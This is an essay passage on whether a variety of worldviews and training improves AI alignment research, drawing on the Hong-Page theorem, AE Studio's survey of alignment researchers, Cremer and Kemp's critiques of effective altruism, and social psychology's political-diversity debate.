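Hong and Page's theorem is that, under certain conditions, a random group drawn from a large enough pool will almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem's assumptions contain nearly all of its conclusion. Hong and Page assume that no individual always finds the best answer, and that whenever a group falls short of the best answer, somebody in the pool can improve on the one it has. A large enough random group will include the people who can make these improvements, so it won't get stuck before reaching the best answer. The pool can also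 contain many copies of the same problem-solver, so as it grows, the group of the best individuals becomes copies of the single best one, who all get stuck in the same places. Thompson thought it was a misuse of mathematics to present the theorem as proof that diversity matters more than ability.

I think she is right about the theorem. The simulation doesn't rely on copies, but its result depends on the problem. When Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and their colleagues made the ring smoother in 2019, so that nearby numbers were similar, the group of the best individuals often won. Random numbers have no pattern for experts to learn, but most real research problems have some.

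### Do varied people do varied research?

"Diversity" in these models means different step lengths, or different opinions about which treatment works. The models don't include religious or political beliefs. Hiring more Catholics or conservatives would help in the way the models describe only if their beliefs led them to try different approaches.

Stubborn scientists like those Zollman describes do sometimes help a field. In 1931 the priest and physicist Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single dense "atom". Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the idea partly because it sounded too much like divine creation, though Lemaître insisted that his theory had nothing to do with religion. Hoyle helped to develop a rival theory in which the universe has no beginning, and he kept defending it as the evidence against it grew stronger. He was wrong, but astronomers tested the big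 bang theory more thoroughly because they had a serious alternative to compare it with.

AE Studio's 2024 survey provides a little evidence about alignment researchers. The company trained a program that predicted their opinions about AI better than chance from their answers to personality and moral questionnaires. The best predictor of whether someone supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development was how much they valued liberty. Women were somewhat more likely to want a multidisciplinary field and slightly less likely to see alignment as mainly about controlling AI.

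This suggests that a person's moral outlook is somewhat connected to their views on AI policy. It is much weaker evidence about research. With about 125 people and a long list of traits, some traits will predict people's views only by coincidence. For example, one of the program's best predictors of whether someone saw promise in research on controlling AI was their self-control score.

Training probably matters more than religion for most technical work. If Ruth and Tom learned interpretability from the same supervisor, they will probably analyze a neural network in the same way. A neuroscientist or an economist who shared all of Tom's philosophical views might try something neither Ruth nor Tom would think of. Religion seems more likely to change which questions people ask, as in Brian Cutter's paper on machines and souls. So a variety of worldviews should help fairly directly with research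 on values, consciousness or policy, but for research on how to find a deceptive model, I would look first for a variety of training.

### Gaps in alignment research

The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed generally doubted that existing work covered the range of plausible approaches, or that the field was on course to solve alignment before anyone builds AI with human-level general abilities. More than 55 percent agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary.

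These answers don't show that a shared worldview caused the gaps. The respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about testing what models can do, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. AE Studio suspected that people prefer the popular areas because they can make quicker, more measurable and more prestigious progress there. A researcher with a one-year grant would feel that pressure whatever their religious beliefs. The field is also small and young, so it would have gaps even if its members had very different worldviews.

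The respondents who specified which disciplines they wanted more of named psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. A field could recruit from all of these and remain almost entirely secular. AE Studio also has a stake in the result, since it specialises in what it calls neglected approaches. To connect the gaps with worldview, someone would need to list the missing approaches and ask why people hadn't tried each one.

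### An effective altruist's objections

Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher in Oxford, makes the fullest version of the complaint from inside effective altruism in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020). She accepts that people who agree get more done. But she argues that the movement wants to find out what is good for all of humanity over the very long term, which nobody knows, so it will make mistakes and needs people who can spot them.

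She distinguishes between assumptions that people have examined and agreed on, assumptions that they know have alternatives but haven't examined, and "mute" assumptions that they don't realise they are making. Exposing the mute ones takes a member who disagrees strongly and whom the others take seriously. But such members may keep quiet or leave because they worry about looking slow. The leaders then hear less criticism and go on hiring and funding people like themselves. She cites a 2019 survey in which 81 percent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, and an earlier one in which about 23 percent of academic philosophers did.

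Cremer based much of this on her own experience between 2015 and 2020. She said she didn't know how far it applied to the movement as a whole, and asked for research on how much agreement is useful. The replies on the forum were mostly friendly. Several commenters conceded that people deferred too much to leaders, while others disputed her main argument.

One commenter thought she had overestimated the movement's ambition. He argued that it is more like an interest group for future people than a body that will decide humanity's future, and that an interest group can reasonably prefer efficiency. Preventing extinction is good under almost every ethical theory, so the group doesn't need to represent them all.

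This defence works well for a campaign or a charity, but less well for alignment researchers inside AI companies. An environmental group doesn't write the laws it lobbies for, whereas these researchers help decide how a chatbot will answer millions of people's questions about grief, abortion and God.

Another commenter argued that a movement should start out uniform and become more varied later, because a uniform group attracts talented people and gets things done, while one that starts out vague may never agree on anything. That may be how movements grow, but founders choose the early members, who then choose later ones. A group that plans to diversify later therefore has to do it while its early members still hold most of the jobs.

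A third commenter distinguished people in an "emergency mindset," who accept being wrong about many things as long as humanity survives, from people in a "reflection mindset," who worry more that humanity will survive and then build the wrong future. This is Zollman's trade-off between speed and reliability. The right balance depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and alignment researchers' estimates of that differ by decades.

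Some suggestions would reduce the conflict. One commenter thought the most useful people may be those who quietly belong to several communities, such as effective altruists who are also academics or Quakers. Another compared altruism to Christianity, in which each denomination is fairly uniform but people can move between them, so Christians as a whole keep trying new things. By analogy, MIRI could be full of people who agree with one another, as long as other alignment institutions were full of people who disagree with it and researchers could change jobs without losing their reputations.

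### Whose catastrophe?

A year later, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a related criticism of the study of existential risk. They argue that the field grew up around a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the unusual views of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. Strong longtermists think that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

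The paper's best example of how this affects the research is Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which included a permanent failure to reach advanced technology. That definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years in which people live sustainably and as equals without inventing much. Most people would not put these two futures in the same category. Someone who called both "existential risks" in a report to a government would be passing on a contested moral view, perhaps without realising it.

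Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be right, but they consider it risky to rely on only one such view when nobody knows which is correct. They recommend studying how likely catastrophes are, and what would cause them, separately from how bad they would be. Ruth and Tom could then work together on the chance that AI kills everyone without first agreeing about the moral importance of people who haven't been born. Cremer and Kemp admit that the two subjects can't be separated completely, because somebody still has to decide which outcomes to study.

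One complaint in Cremer and Kemp's paper is now dated. They wrote that researchers rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies, and blamed the techno-utopian approach for making this seem impossible or undesirable. In AE Studio's survey three years later, more than 60 percent of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began as a transhumanist, now wants a ban on superhuman AI. People evidently changed their minds about the policy without giving up the worldview.

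The paper's reception also became evidence in the argument. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and had lost friends and collaborators. She said that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied publicly that they would hold nothing against the pair. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, offered to pay for more such criticism.

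Both accounts could be true. Scholars may censor themselves because they expect a funder to be angry, even if the funder wouldn't be. A critic in the discussion offered another explanation, that the paper annoyed people because it tried to cover too much and asserted more than it argued for. Readers can judge the paper but can't see the private conversations, so it is hard to say how much each explanation accounts for.

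One person in the discussion argued that funders may require agreement, since a Christian foundation can insist on belief in the Bible and an animal charity can insist that applicants care about animals. Another replied that a funder who wants to learn about a subject should judge how well people study it, not what they conclude. The two positions are compatible, since an alignment funder can insist that applicants want to prevent disasters and still pay for research that might show the danger is small. But the same people usually judge both the applicant's commitment and the quality of the work, and they may find it hard to see the quality of work whose conclusions they reject.

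### What happened in social psychology

Social psychologists have had a similar argument with better data. *Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science*, a 2015 paper by José Duarte and five co-authors, including Jonathan Haidt and Philip Tetlock, reported that liberals in American psychology outnumbered conservatives by more than ten to one. In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, progressives outnumbered conservatives by about 17 to one, although many people chose neither label.

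Duarte and his co-authors described how a shared worldview could damage research. One study they criticised measured people's "denial" of environmental problems partly by asking whether the Earth has plenty of natural resources if people learn how to develop them. Someone could answer yes out of optimism about technology while accepting every fact about pollution. A conservative colleague would probably have objected to the question before the study began. The study illustrates Longino's argument about background assumptions.

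When Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers surveyed social and personality psychologists in 2012, more than a third said they would be at least somewhat inclined to favour a liberal over an equally qualified conservative for a job. Nobody has asked alignment researchers the same question about politics or religion.

Critics replied in the same journal issue. Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen argued that a large majority of self-described Democrats isn't evidence of a leftward bias in the research. Anthony Washburn, Scott Morgan and Linda Skitka proposed a checklist to help psychologists look for bias in their own studies, which would be quicker than changing who becomes a psychologist.

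In 2020 Diego Reinero and colleagues published a direct test. People on both sides of the dispute helped design it, including Jarret Crawford, one of Duarte's co-authors. The researchers had people from across the political spectrum rate the slant of 194 published psychology articles whose studies other scientists had tried to repeat. Liberal-leaning findings were no less likely to hold up than conservative-leaning ones. They also found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings in either direction held up less often.

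This counts against the fear that a one-sided field produces unreliable results, but it doesn't address which questions the field never studies or whether it labels its results accurately. A study that measures optimism and labels it "denial" could replicate perfectly. I expect alignment to be similar, with secular teams confirming one another's measurements of how "helpful" a chatbot is even if religious users find it useless. The comparison applies much less to interpretability, where the questions have little to do with politics or faith.

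### Agreeing without common foundations

People can often agree on what to do even when they disagree about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorised agreement". When the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s, the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

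In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. They were concerned about the split between people who study AI's present harms and people who worry about much more powerful future systems. Both groups could support independent audits, for example, the first to catch discrimination and the second to catch deception. Neither would have to persuade the other about which harm matters more, and both would gain influence by asking for the same thing.

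Agreements that leave out people's reasons tend to fail when somebody has to fill in the details. An auditor with money for one test has to choose between testing for discrimination and testing for deception, and the choice depends on those reasons. Ruth and Tom might agree that companies should test their models under pressure. But if a test involves threatening a model thousands of times, Ruth might want to limit it in case the model can suffer, while Tom would see no reason to. Their agreement would still have got the testing programme started, which may be worth a good deal in an urgent field.

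Researchers can also agree on how to check one another's work. Navaie's code of research norms, from July 2026, is meant to make safety claims easy for outsiders to inspect and challenge, not to certify that any AI system is safe. Reviewers would rate each paper on the code's eight principles, using a three-level scale. In a trial on eight alignment papers, agreement between scores was 0.79, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is good for a new scoring system, but eight papers is a very small sample.

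The code applies Strevens's idea to a subject where his iron rule is hardest to follow. Researchers can't test a dangerous machine by letting it kill someone, so they have to argue from indirect evidence that it won't. Navaie wants them to report the worst results as well as the average ones. If only one laboratory adopted the code, it might publish more slowly than its rivals, so Navaie treats adoption as a problem for funders, journals and laboratories to solve together.

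Even this code isn't neutral between worldviews. It calls for examining every safety claim as though it were false, and for stronger evidence when a failure would be worse or irreversible. That puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a system is safe, as the worried participants in the 2023 forecasting study wanted and the sceptics did not, so Tom might hesitate to sign.
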